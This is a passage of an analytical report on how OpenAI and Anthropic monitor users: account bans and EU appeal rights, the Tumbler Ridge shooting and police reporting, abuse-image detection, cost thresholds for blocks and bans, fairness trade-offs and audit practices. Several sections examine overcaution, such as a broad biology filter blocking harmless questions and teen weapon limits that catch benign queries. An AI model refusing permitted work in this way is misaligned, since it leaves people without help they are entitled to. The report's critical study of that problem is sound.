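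A default decision may not restore anyone's account. The centre doesn't receive consistent information on whether platforms follow its rulings. It knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform complied with a decision that it should have removed a harmful post, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

Outside review of AI bans would face the same difficulty and others. The evidence may consist of months of private conversations, which the user may not want a stranger to read. The company may also refuse to explain exactly what its classifier detected, for fear of helping attackers.

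### Which parts of ChatGPT and Claude the act covers

A private chatbot conversation doesn't fit the definition of an online platform well, because the company doesn't show it to the public. So it isn't clear whether someone banned for a private question can use Articles 20 and 21.

OpenAI's EU report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20 but doesn't specify which. OpenAI also counts some warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures don't show how many people lost access.

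Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the act. The overview doesn't list them, but they probably include web search and publicly shared conversations. Anthropic's *Reporting, Blocking, and Removing Content from Claude* explains how people can report or block content in both. A ban from Claude also ends access to these features, so a lawyer might argue that the ban falls under the act.

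ChatGPT now has additional duties because of its size. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT search had about 185.6 million monthly users there in the six months to September. Anthropic says Claude had far fewer than 45 million users in the EU in the six months to October 2025.

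The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* explains that OpenAI must assess and reduce the wider risks of its service, including risks to fundamental rights, by January 2027. The designation doesn't make ChatGPT an online platform, so it doesn't by itself give banned users a right to outside dispute settlement.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the status of the chat function is unresolved, but think it may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment. They add that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. If regulators accept that wrongful bans threaten fundamental rights, researchers might be able to run something like a random audit without waiting for the company to volunteer.

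Even a user with a right to outside review might struggle to find someone to provide it. None of the dispute bodies on the Commission's list mentions ChatGPT or Claude, and several specialise in particular social networks. A Hungarian body accepts all types of disputes, but only in Hungarian. Google limits outside dispute settlement to certain services that count as online platforms, and its *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* states that the company isn't bound by the results.

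### Automated decisions under EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a platform. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may still make such decisions when a contract requires them, but it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

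The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a case in which Meta had limited the reach of a user's political messages. A court found that the contract exception didn't justify the restriction, because no human had taken part in the decision and the user couldn't contest it. It also held that Meta had to show it had given useful information about the logic of its automated decisions.

To invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, a wrongly banned ChatGPT user would have to show that the decision was fully automated and that its effect was significant. The first would be difficult, because OpenAI says that the violations behind account terminations typically come from manual review. The second seems plausible for a developer whose business depends on the account, but much less so for someone who lost a single answer. Request classifiers, which make by far the most automated decisions, may therefore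 fall largely outside Article 22.

The GDPR also gives people a right to see their data, which could help a banned user find out what triggered the ban. Mekić used this right against X in a separate case. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the court ordered X to explain the factors behind the automated decision. X faced a penalty of €4,000 a day if it didn't comply.

In April 2026, an appeal court ordered X to give a user extensive access to his data after a temporary automated restriction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. If this was Mekić's case, as the details suggest, the ruling came two and a half years after the restriction. That is far too late to help someone who relies on their account for work, but such rulings can push companies to give other users better explanations.

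### Outside Europe

OpenAI also has pages on how it complies with online safety laws in Britain and Australia and with a Brazilian law on children's use of digital services. These laws mainly aim to protect people from harmful content rather than from mistaken bans. In the United States, no federal law gives chatbot users a general right to a statement of reasons or an independent review.

Users in these countries can use the same appeal forms as Europeans, and they may be able to sue for breach of contract. But companies usually write their terms to give themselves wide discretion over closing accounts, and a lawyer would cost far more than most subscriptions. A large customer can negotiate better terms in advance or threaten to leave. For most individuals, the company that banned them also makes the final decision on whether the ban was a mistake.

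## Missed misuse and mistaken reports to authorities

People harmed by misuse that a monitor missed have nothing to appeal, unlike a wrongly banned user, who can at least ask the company to reconsider. Mistaken reports to the authorities are also hard to undo, because the company can't call off an investigation once it has started.

### An account that OpenAI banned but didn't report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at a local school before taking her own life. DW reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

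The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI had identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned it, but didn't see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a police report.

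People at OpenAI seem to have disagreed about whether to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had described gun violence scenarios over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed contacting the police, but management decided against it. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a police spokesman who confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

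The monitor correctly flagged the account in June, so a more sensitive classifier wouldn't have helped at that point. If there was a mistake, people made it when they decided what to do with the flag. Later, OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back missed the attacker's second account. The company discovered that account after the police released her name.

Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed to take the conversations seriously and find legal grounds to act, months before anything happened. But they could have compared the conversations with anything else they knew about her, which OpenAI couldn't do. The ban alone did little to protect anyone, since she could still carry out an attack and OpenAI could no longer see what she was saying on that account.

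The families suffered most from this failure, but the public is also paying for it. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, saying it has had to pay for a replacement school and mental health care, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province also alleges that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who had recommended contacting the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims in the separate legal action by survivors and others.

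OpenAI has refused to give the provincial government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). So the public can't judge how clear the warning was.

### What OpenAI changed

By the time Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police, OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for reporting users to them. Under the new rules, a user may count as an imminent and credible risk without ever mentioning a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account it banned in June had these rules been in place. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

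O'Leary wrote in her letter that this work began "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. If so, OpenAI might have had a second chance to report the account by applying the new criteria to people it had already banned. She doesn't mention any such review. Companies that change their criteria usually have a strong reason to look at new cases first, but old bans for violence are few, and they involve people reviewers have already worried about.

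In October, OpenAI announced restrictions that will also affect many harmless users. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A history teacher or a journalist will face the same limits as someone planning a copycat attack. The tighter rules on weapons for teenagers apply even to a question that "appears harmless", according to Chen's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). These rules add a safety margin, like Anthropic's in biology, and will also apply to adults whom OpenAI mistakes for teenagers.

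More flags also require more reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

### How companies detect child-abuse images

Companies report child sexual abuse material far more often than violence. US law requires online services to report apparent abuse material to the national clearinghouse once they know about it, and largely protects them from lawsuits over good-faith reports. A company that is unsure therefore has good reason to report.

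*Hash matching* finds copies of known files. The company computes a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, for each uploaded image and compares it with a list of fingerprints from images that people have identified as abuse. Some hashes barely change when someone resizes or compresses an image, so small edits don't prevent a match. A match can still be wrong if the list contains a mistake or two different images have similar fingerprints, but in most cases a person has already judged essentially the same picture.

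New abuse material has no fingerprint on the list, so companies look for it with a classifier that estimates from the image itself whether it shows abuse. That depends on how old the person looks and whether the picture is sexual, and no human reviewer has already checked the picture. Some relevant facts, such as why the picture was taken, aren't in the image. A close-up of a child's rash may look identical whether a parent took it for a doctor or someone else took it for another purpose.

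New abuse material is rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a company scans 100 million images, of which 1,000 are new abuse material. If its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.001% of the harmless images, it would produce 900 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Much would then depend on the people who check the flags.

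These are the published totals for the first half of 2026:

| Company | Reports to the clearinghouse | Known files | Classifier for new material | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15,079 | 12,614 | 2,018 | 193 |
| OpenAI | 126,597 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

About 13% of Anthropic's reports came from the more error-prone method. The "other" reports concern grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. The three categories add up to 14,825 reports, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,226 pieces of reported content, slightly fewer than its number of reports, so at least a few hundred reports probably didn't include a file.

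Neither company publishes how many of its reports were wrong, or how many a person checked before they were sent. Even a small error rate would affect a fair number of people. If 2% of Anthropic's classifier reports were mistaken, that would be about 40 in six months. A 0.1% error rate at OpenAI would mean about 127. The companies may not know their error rates, since investigators don't necessarily tell them when they drop a case.

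The same methods are likely to spread. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release of a new detection tool and guidance for developers. Small services could use it to catch abuse they now miss, but if many use the same tool, they will also share its blind spots and false positives.

### The father whom police cleared

The best-known false report of this kind came from Google rather than an AI company. Kashmir Hill described it in the New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom she calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video consultation, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribed antibiotics.

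Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier for new material flagged them. Two days after taking the photos, he lost his account, including his email, contacts and family photos. He also lost his phone number because he used Google's mobile service, so he could no longer receive the codes he needed to log in elsewhere. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. It had also found a family video that it considered a violation, but he could no longer open the video to see why.

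Google's report led police to investigate Mark, and officers obtained warrants and searched everything in his account, including his location history, messages and internet searches. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. He found out about the investigation by post in December, ten months after the consultation.

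Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again, without success. Google told Hill it stood by its decision. It did not have to follow the police. They had decided whether there was evidence of a crime, while Google was applying its own rules about what customers may store. The investigator said he couldn't help with the account. Mark considered suing but decided it would cost too much.

The case also suggests that human review may not catch such mistakes. According to Hill, Google has staff confirm what its classifier finds, so a person had probably looked at the photos. That person saw them without the nurse's message, and would have needed to know about the consultation to recognise the mistake. A parent who uploads a similar photo to a chatbot and asks what the rash might be provides some of that context, but it only helps if the reviewer can read the question.

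### Reports about violent talk

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement about possible violence. In the first half of the year, it sent an average of about 63,000 reports per quarter to the child-protection clearinghouse, roughly 300 times as many. Part of the difference is legal. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) explains that the US Stored Communications Act lets companies voluntarily share user data in an emergency but sets no specific standard for when they should.

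OpenAI says these reports help to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, or which countries they went to. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those numbers. For now, the evidence is a few cases that reached the news.

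One of them seems to have been a clear success. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. According to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), the officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Officers then visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his harassing messages to her, which showed that the danger wasn't confined to the chat. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation.

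A Brazilian case described by Rijo is harder to judge. The authorities accuse a farmer of spending two months discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's information reached Brazil through the FBI. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file had no replies either. Messages without replies can mislead, because a user who types "then I shoot him" may be confessing to a plan or continuing a story that the chatbot began.

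Anthropic also makes such reports, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses two of them. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company informed the police the following Tuesday morning. The man later said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been charged. If he was joking, the report was in effect a mistake, though a reasonable one, but the three-day delay might have been too long if he had been serious.

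In the other case, a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and, the next night, that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and she faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. Brinsa objects that Anthropic hasn't published the threshold for a report or said who makes the decision, though he doesn't think it should have kept quiet in either case.

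### How readily should companies call the police?

The plaintiffs from Tumbler Ridge have a strong argument for a lower threshold for reporting users to police. Most people recover from a mistaken police visit, though it is frightening, while a missed threat can end in murder. OpenAI has also conceded that its old criteria were too strict for this case. Huxiu compares the problem to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Supporters of a lower threshold could argue that a company that reads a murder plan has a similar duty.

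But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what he meant, while a reviewer usually has only text from one of hundreds of millions of users, very few of whom will ever attack anyone. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts, and 10 of those users will go on to commit serious violence. Under a strict threshold, the company reports 100 accounts, including 5 of the 10. Under a looser one, it reports 1,000, including 8. By reporting 900 more accounts, the company identifies 3 more attackers but also reports 897 other people to the police. These figures are invented, but loosening a threshold is likely to add more mistaken reports for each additional attacker identified, because the clearest cases are reported first.

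Finding 3 attackers in 900 reports is harder to justify because, for some of the people reported, a police visit would be worse than a short conversation. OpenAI said after the shooting that it tries not to report too readily because an unexpected police visit can be distressing. Someone in a mental health crisis may panic when armed officers arrive, and such encounters sometimes end in injury or death. In some countries, the police may be the greater danger.

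Huxiu argues that users who fear monitoring will also censor themselves, which hides the people who most need help. A new mother with unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby, for instance, usually has no wish to act on them, and a calm answer might persuade her to see a doctor. If she expects to be reported, she may tell nobody. OpenAI tries to limit this effect by treating self-harm differently. Gizmodo explains that ChatGPT steers people who want to hurt themselves towards help, while threats to others go to human review and possibly to the police. This distinction fails when someone threatens both themselves and another person, as the Florida man did when he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend and then himself.

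Supporters of a lower reporting threshold can reply that people already fear being reported, since companies read and report some conversations now, and that nobody has measured how many more people a lower threshold would silence. The second point is fair, but nobody has measured how many attacks a lower threshold would prevent either.

Fiction writers are less likely to be reported by mistake than it may seem, at least if the review works properly. OpenAI says its reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and 200 pages of a thriller look different from a plan to wait in a particular car park. The risk is greater for someone who role-plays in the first person without saying it is a story, or if the police see only the user's side of the conversation.

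Errors that already affect minorities could do more harm if they led to police reports. Some filters misread African American English, and a reviewer who doesn't know a dialect may take a boast or a song lyric literally. Nobody has published evidence that this happens in reports to the police, but if it did, the people reported would often have more reason than others to fear a police visit.

The Tumbler Ridge case supports changing the rule for referring accounts to the police, but not making the classifiers more sensitive. An automated system had already flagged the attacker's account, human reviewers had examined it, and about a dozen employees had discussed calling the police. A rule that sends cases like hers to the police, or at least to an outside expert, would add few reports, since few accounts cause that much concern. More sensitive classifiers would add a great many reports and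 wouldn't have changed the decision in June not to call the police.

Companies can also contact someone other than the police. OpenAI already alerts some parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact. A friend who knows the user can tell a dark joke from a threat more easily than a stranger can. But because the user chooses the contact in advance, the alert is unlikely to go to a person the user plans to harm, such as a former girlfriend.

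## How the distribution of errors should shape deployment

A company deciding whether to call the police must weigh the harm of reporting an innocent person against the harm of ignoring a dangerous one. It faces the same choice, usually with less at stake, when it blocks a request or closes an account. Decision theory has a simple rule for such choices, but the rule depends only on the total harm, not on who suffers it.

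### When a flag justifies a response

Let p be the probability that a flagged use really is misuse. Call the cost of acting against a harmless user C_FP, and the cost of letting misuse through C_FN. If the company acts, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × C_FN. Acting is better when:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

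The table applies this to a misuse that would do $500,000 of harm. All the dollar figures are invented.

| Response | Cost if the user was harmless | Act when the probability of misuse exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Block one request | $5 | 0.001% |
| Ban the account | $2,000 | 0.4% |
| Report to the police | $50,000 | 9% |

With these costs, misuse has to be about 9,000 times more likely to justify a police report than to justify a block.

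A threshold of 0.4% for a ban still sounds outrageous, since about 250 innocent people would lose their accounts for every abuser. The rule allows it because 250 bans at $2,000 each cost no more than one missed misuse, and because it compares the ban with doing nothing. Companies usually have a milder option. Suppose that a block alone would prevent 90% of the harm. A ban then adds only $50,000 of protection, while costing each harmless user another $1,995, so the threshold rises almost tenfold:

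1,995 ÷ (1,995 + 50,000) ≈ 3.8%

The rule also applies to each flag separately, so a monitor's average precision can be misleading. In the worked example, 90 of the 590 flags were correct, a precision of 15%, which is above the 9% needed for a police report. But if the 100 most suspicious flags include 85 of the correct ones, only 5 of the other 490 are correct, or about 1%. The company shouldn't report any of those 490 based on the flag alone.

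To use the rule, a company needs real probabilities, which classifier scores often aren't. For example, NSFW-T gave the harmless skateboarding prompt in African American English a score of 0.92. A company can estimate the real probability for that score by having people review a sample of flags with it, but it would need to do this separately for each dialect.

### What the rule leaves out

This rule counts each wrong block as a $5 cost, so a thousand wrong blocks total $5,000 whether a thousand people lose one answer each or ten people lose a hundred each. The second case is probably worse, because people who keep getting blocked can no longer plan their work around the tool, and the total doesn't include that harm.

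The company also sets the threshold without bearing most of the costs. If a wrongful ban costs the user $2,000 and the company $200 in revenue, a company that counts only its own loss will lower its threshold for a ban from 0.4% to 0.04%. If it also expects to pay only $5,000 of the $500,000 that a victim of misuse loses, the threshold rises to 3.8%. So a company that considers only its own costs may be too harsh or too lenient, depending on which costs it can avoid.

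The cost of the same response also varies between people. A block might cost someone who wanted help with homework about $5, but it might cost a defender in the middle of an attack, as at Hugging Face, $5,000. That would raise the threshold for blocking from 0.001% to 1%. This is a good reason for verified access, even if verified users were no more honest than anyone else.

### The argument from catastrophic harm

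Anthropic defended Fable 5's broad biology filter by arguing that misuse in this field "could potentially be catastrophic". It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also warned that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a filter that stops only obviously dangerous requests would miss the disguised ones.

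The cost rule seems to strongly support blocking even when misuse is very unlikely. If a biological attack would do $1 trillion of harm, a block that costs $5 is worthwhile whenever the chance of misuse exceeds one in 200 billion.

One objection is that this argument can justify blocking anything. Nobody can show that a question about bread has less than a one in 200 billion chance of coming from a terrorist.

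The best reply is that the company has used the wrong value for C_FN, the cost of a missed misuse. That cost is the harm of an attack multiplied by how much the answer raises the chance of one. If an answer would raise an attacker's chance of success by one in a billion, C_FN is $1,000 rather than $1 trillion, and the threshold for a block is 0.5%. If the answer gives an attacker nothing useful, a block isn't justified even if the person asking intends an attack. The argument therefore depends on evidence about what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give attackers capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That may be true of virology, but it can't be true of basic biology such as natural selection in giraffes.

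Anthropic could answer that it never thought the giraffe question was dangerous. It blocked such questions because its classifier couldn't yet draw a precise line, and a wide safety margin made it less likely that dangerous requests would slip through. This is a better argument, but the company then has to show that the margin is worth its own cost. Suppose that a filter has a core, which covers dangerous and dual-use requests, and a margin around it:

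| Part of the filter | Fall in the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack | Expected harm avoided | Harmless requests blocked | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 9 in 100,000 | $90 million | 3 million | $15 million |
| Margin | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 17 million | $85 million |
| Whole filter | 10 in 100,000 | $100 million | 20 million | $100 million |

The whole filter breaks even, but only because the core is so valuable. The company would do much better without the margin. But if the margin cut the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000, it would be worth keeping. These numbers are invented too, and no company has published an estimate of what its margin adds. Anthropic later narrowed the filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. This suggests it came to see much of the original margin as unnecessary.

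Another objection is that attackers can move to a model without filters. If nine in ten would get equally good help elsewhere, the filter prevents only a tenth of the harm, and C_FN should be a tenth as large. Supporters of filters can reasonably reply that switching takes time and skill, and that the strongest models may offer help that no unfiltered model can match. But these replies imply that the filter mainly stops amateurs, who find it hardest to switch. The state programmes that Anthropic cites have the money and staff to run their own models.

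A filter's value also changes over time. It protects less as unfiltered models catch up. If a company improves its own model enough to stay well ahead, the filter protects more, but blocked researchers also miss out on more. Either way, a margin that made sense at launch may not six months later, so the company should set a date to review it.

The most serious objection is that blocking doctors and defenders can also lead to deaths. An estimate of $5 per wrongful block is far too low for a virologist whose vaccine reaches patients a month late. Anthropic replies that a weaker model still answers her and that it is developing verified access for researchers. But a weaker answer hinders her more than it hinders most users, and verified access won't help her until she can get it.

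The argument from catastrophe therefore justifies a broad filter for a limited time, if the model offers attackers something new and the response to a flag is mild. It doesn't justify harsher treatment of the people the filter catches. A flag in the safety margin is almost no evidence against the user, so it shouldn't count towards a ban.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

*Equal false-positive rates* means that harmless users in every group are equally likely to be flagged. *Equal precision* means that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the user belongs to. Both sound fair, but a monitor usually can't achieve both if one group misuses the product more often than another.

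This conflict became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, software that some American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't go on to reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in a 2017 paper why both could be right. Her result follows from the definition of precision, which she rearranged to give the false-positive rate:

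false-positive rate = base rate × share caught × (1 − precision) ÷ (precision × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misuse in each of two groups. Misuse makes up 1% of use in group A and 0.1% in group B. The table shows what happens when the company equalises either precision or the false-positive rate across the two groups.

| What the company equalises | Group | False-positive rate | Precision |
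|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A | 0.91% | 50% |
| Precision | B | 0.09% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | A | 0.5% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | B | 0.5% | 15% |

If a monitor's precision is the same for both groups, it is ten times as likely to flag a harmless user in group A as one in group B. If its false-positive rate is the same instead, a flag in group B is far more likely to be a mistake than a flag in group A.

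The company could equalise both the false-positive rate and precision across the two groups only by catching a different share of misuse in each. To give group A the same 0.09% false-positive rate as group B while keeping precision at 50%, it would have to catch only 9% of the misuse in group A. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016, that risk scores can meet their three fairness conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

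Equal false-positive rates across groups are a better standard for blocks, because a block doesn't accuse anyone and a harmless user cares about how often it interrupts her. A company can set a maximum rate for every group rather than require exact equality, since it could make the rates equal by blocking more harmless users in the group with the lower rate, which would help nobody.

A ban is a judgment that someone broke the rules, so it needs to be reliable for everyone. In group B, 85% of bans would be wrong under the equal false-positive rates in the table. The company should therefore require a minimum precision well above 50% in every group. It also has to measure harm per person, because an account that sends more requests has more chances to trigger a mistaken flag.

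Even with equal precision, an honest penetration tester in group A would face ten times the usual risk of being wrongly flagged, because some of the other people who ask similar questions are criminals. More evidence can help her without favouring her group. Suppose that human reviewers clear 90% of the harmless users flagged at 50% precision, and mistakenly clear 5% of the abusers. Precision rises to about 90% in both groups, and the false-positive rate in group A falls from 0.91% to 0.09%. The tester's risk is then much smaller, though still higher than other users'.

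The conflict doesn't excuse errors against dialect speakers, because it arises only when groups differ in how often they attempt misuse. There is no evidence that Chicano English speakers are more likely to ask for help with weapons or hacking. If a filter flags them more often, the classifier is probably at fault, and developers can often improve it with more balanced training data.

A company also can't estimate a group's rate of misuse by counting its own flags. A monitor that wrongly flags more people in one group will make them look more dangerous, and the company may then watch that group more closely.

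### Matching the response to the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI already vary their responses to some extent. Anthropic uses fallbacks, and OpenAI says it considers the seriousness of a violation and the user's history of violations before choosing between a warning, a restriction and a ban.

In its report to the EU for 2024, OpenAI described its automated warnings as a way to educate users about its rules. When a classifier flagged an image as possible child abuse, the company temporarily removed it and a person decided whether to report it. This is sensible because wrongly hiding an image for a while does little harm, and the company can restore it.

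A user can learn from a warning only if it identifies what she did. If a company counts an unexplained warning as evidence of persistent abuse, the user bears the consequences of a mistake she had no chance to correct.

The strength of evidence also depends on whether flags are independent. Ten flags for ten unrelated requests are stronger evidence of misuse than ten flags for the same question in different words, or for one old security script that the classifier rereads at every turn. Companies that count strikes should count repeated flags like these as one strike.

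### Trying a monitor before it takes effect

A company can run a monitor silently before letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its 2026 classifier. That trial measured how often the classifier would flag an exchange. A company could learn much more by having people read the flagged exchanges. At that classifier's rate, a million exchanges produce about 500 flags, few enough for a small team to read.

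The company should also count the flags each account would have received, so that it can spot a cluster like the 25 security testers before it bans anyone.

A silent trial may overstate how much misuse a monitor will later stop, because attackers don't change their behaviour in response to a monitor that takes no action. The company also lets misuse through during the trial, unless an older monitor is still running. When a threat is urgent, the company could use fallbacks immediately and delay bans until the trial ends.

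After the trial, the company can apply the monitor to a small share of accounts and expand from there. If a faulty rule would wrongly ban 0.1% of 100 million accounts, trying it on 1% of accounts first would ban 1,000 harmless users instead of 100,000. The company should choose those accounts at random, because otherwise it may be tempted to start with free users, who cost it least when they leave. It should treat an organisation as one unit, so that a test doesn't cut off everyone at a firm like Belo.

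The company should also decide in advance when to suspend a new rule. For example, if the rule bans accounts at three times the rate seen in the silent trial, the system could pause the rule and restore every account it closed, without waiting for appeals. This would sometimes restore real abusers, when a wave of attacks caused the increase. But the company can ban them again after a review, and honest users get their accounts back within hours. Google's mass restoration of accounts in February suggests that this is feasible.

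Automatic reversal doesn't work for police reports, so a new rule for those should start with human review of every case.

### Testing on harmless requests

Companies also need large sets of requests known to be harmless, written by people whose professions or dialects monitors are most likely to misjudge. Nurses, toxicologists and penetration testers know which questions come up in their work, and speakers of Jamaican English know how they write.

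Proving that a monitor has a low error rate takes a large test. If the monitor flags none of n harmless requests, a company can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate for nurses is below 0.1%, the company therefore needs about 3,000 harmless requests from nurses, with none flagged. It would need about 30,000 for ten professions, and more if it also tests each profession in several dialects.

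The test is expensive to build, but a company has to write most of it only once. The company should keep the test requests from the people who train the classifier, because a classifier trained on them will pass without working any better for users. Before seeing the results, it should also set a maximum error rate for the worst-served group as well as for the average.

Anthropic asked a range of experts to comment on its revised biology rules, which is a step in this direction. OpenAI tests its moderation model in different languages. In 2024, it reported a 42% improvement over the previous version on a score that combines precision with the share of harmful content caught, with gains in 98% of the languages tested. That score doesn't show how often the new model wrongly flags a Portuguese speaker, or whether it does so more often than for an English speaker.

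### Auditing what the monitor ignored

Reviewing a random sample of flags or bans shows how often they are mistaken. To find out how much misuse the monitor misses, the company also has to review exchanges the monitor didn't flag, which is much harder because misses are rare. In the earlier example with 100 misuses per million exchanges, the monitor missed 10. Reviewers who read unflagged exchanges at random would find one miss in about every 100,000.

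Reviewers can find more missed misuse by concentrating on exchanges that nearly triggered the monitor. Suppose a million unflagged exchanges contain 10 misses, and 8 of those are among the 1% with the highest scores. Reviewers who read that 1% would find about one miss in every 1,250 exchanges. They should still read some low-scoring exchanges, because a monitor that works poorly in Igbo may give dangerous requests in Igbo very low scores. To estimate the total number of misses, they have to give more weight to misses from groups they sampled more thinly. If they read one in ten high-scoring exchanges and one in a thousand of the others, a miss in the first group counts as ten and a miss in the second as a thousand.

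Such an audit intrudes on people who have done nothing suspicious, because strangers read their conversations. A company can reduce the intrusion by removing names and having a language model screen the sample first, though the model may miss the same misuse that the monitor does. It could also ask for volunteers, but attackers are unlikely to volunteer.

OpenAI says that human raters periodically review its automated systems for accuracy. It doesn't explain how it selects the cases or whether they include unflagged content, and it gave no results in the qualitative part of its 2024 report.

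### Paying people for mistakes

OpenAI promises to reverse mistaken bans but doesn't mention compensation. Compensation would help the person who lost work and give the company a financial reason to count that loss when it sets its thresholds.

A basic scheme would refund the fees for the time an account was closed, extend the subscription, and pay a modest fixed sum for the disruption. It should also refund charges for requests that a classifier wrongly blocked.

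Paying $20 to every user whose ban Anthropic reversed in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $840,000. That total is small for a company of Anthropic's size, though $20 is far less than many of these users may have lost. A fixed payment could attract fraud, because a spammer with thousands of banned accounts might appeal every ban to collect the money. Anthropic could limit payments to accounts with a history of paid use, but free users would then receive nothing for the same mistake.

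Compensation could also make the company less willing to admit mistakes. A reviewer who knows that every reversal costs the company money may reject more appeals. To prevent this, an outside body could decide disputed cases, or part of the payment could be based on a random audit. If auditors find that 2% of bans were wrong but the company reversed only 0.4%, it could pay compensation for the other 1.6% into a fund for users, so that rejecting valid appeals would no longer save it money.

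If companies had to pay only for false positives, they would have an incentive to let more misuse through. Lawsuits by victims, such as those over Tumbler Ridge, create the opposite incentive. Companies should bear losses from both kinds of error, roughly in proportion to the harm each causes other people.

The table summarises what the two companies have said publicly about these practices.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
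|---|---|---|
| Milder responses for weaker evidence | Fallbacks | Warnings, restrictions and extra checks |
| Silent trials | Yes, for its 2026 classifier | No public account |
| Staged rollout with automatic reversal | No public account | No public account |
| Harmless tests by profession and dialect | Expert comments on its biology rules | Tests by language, but not by dialect |
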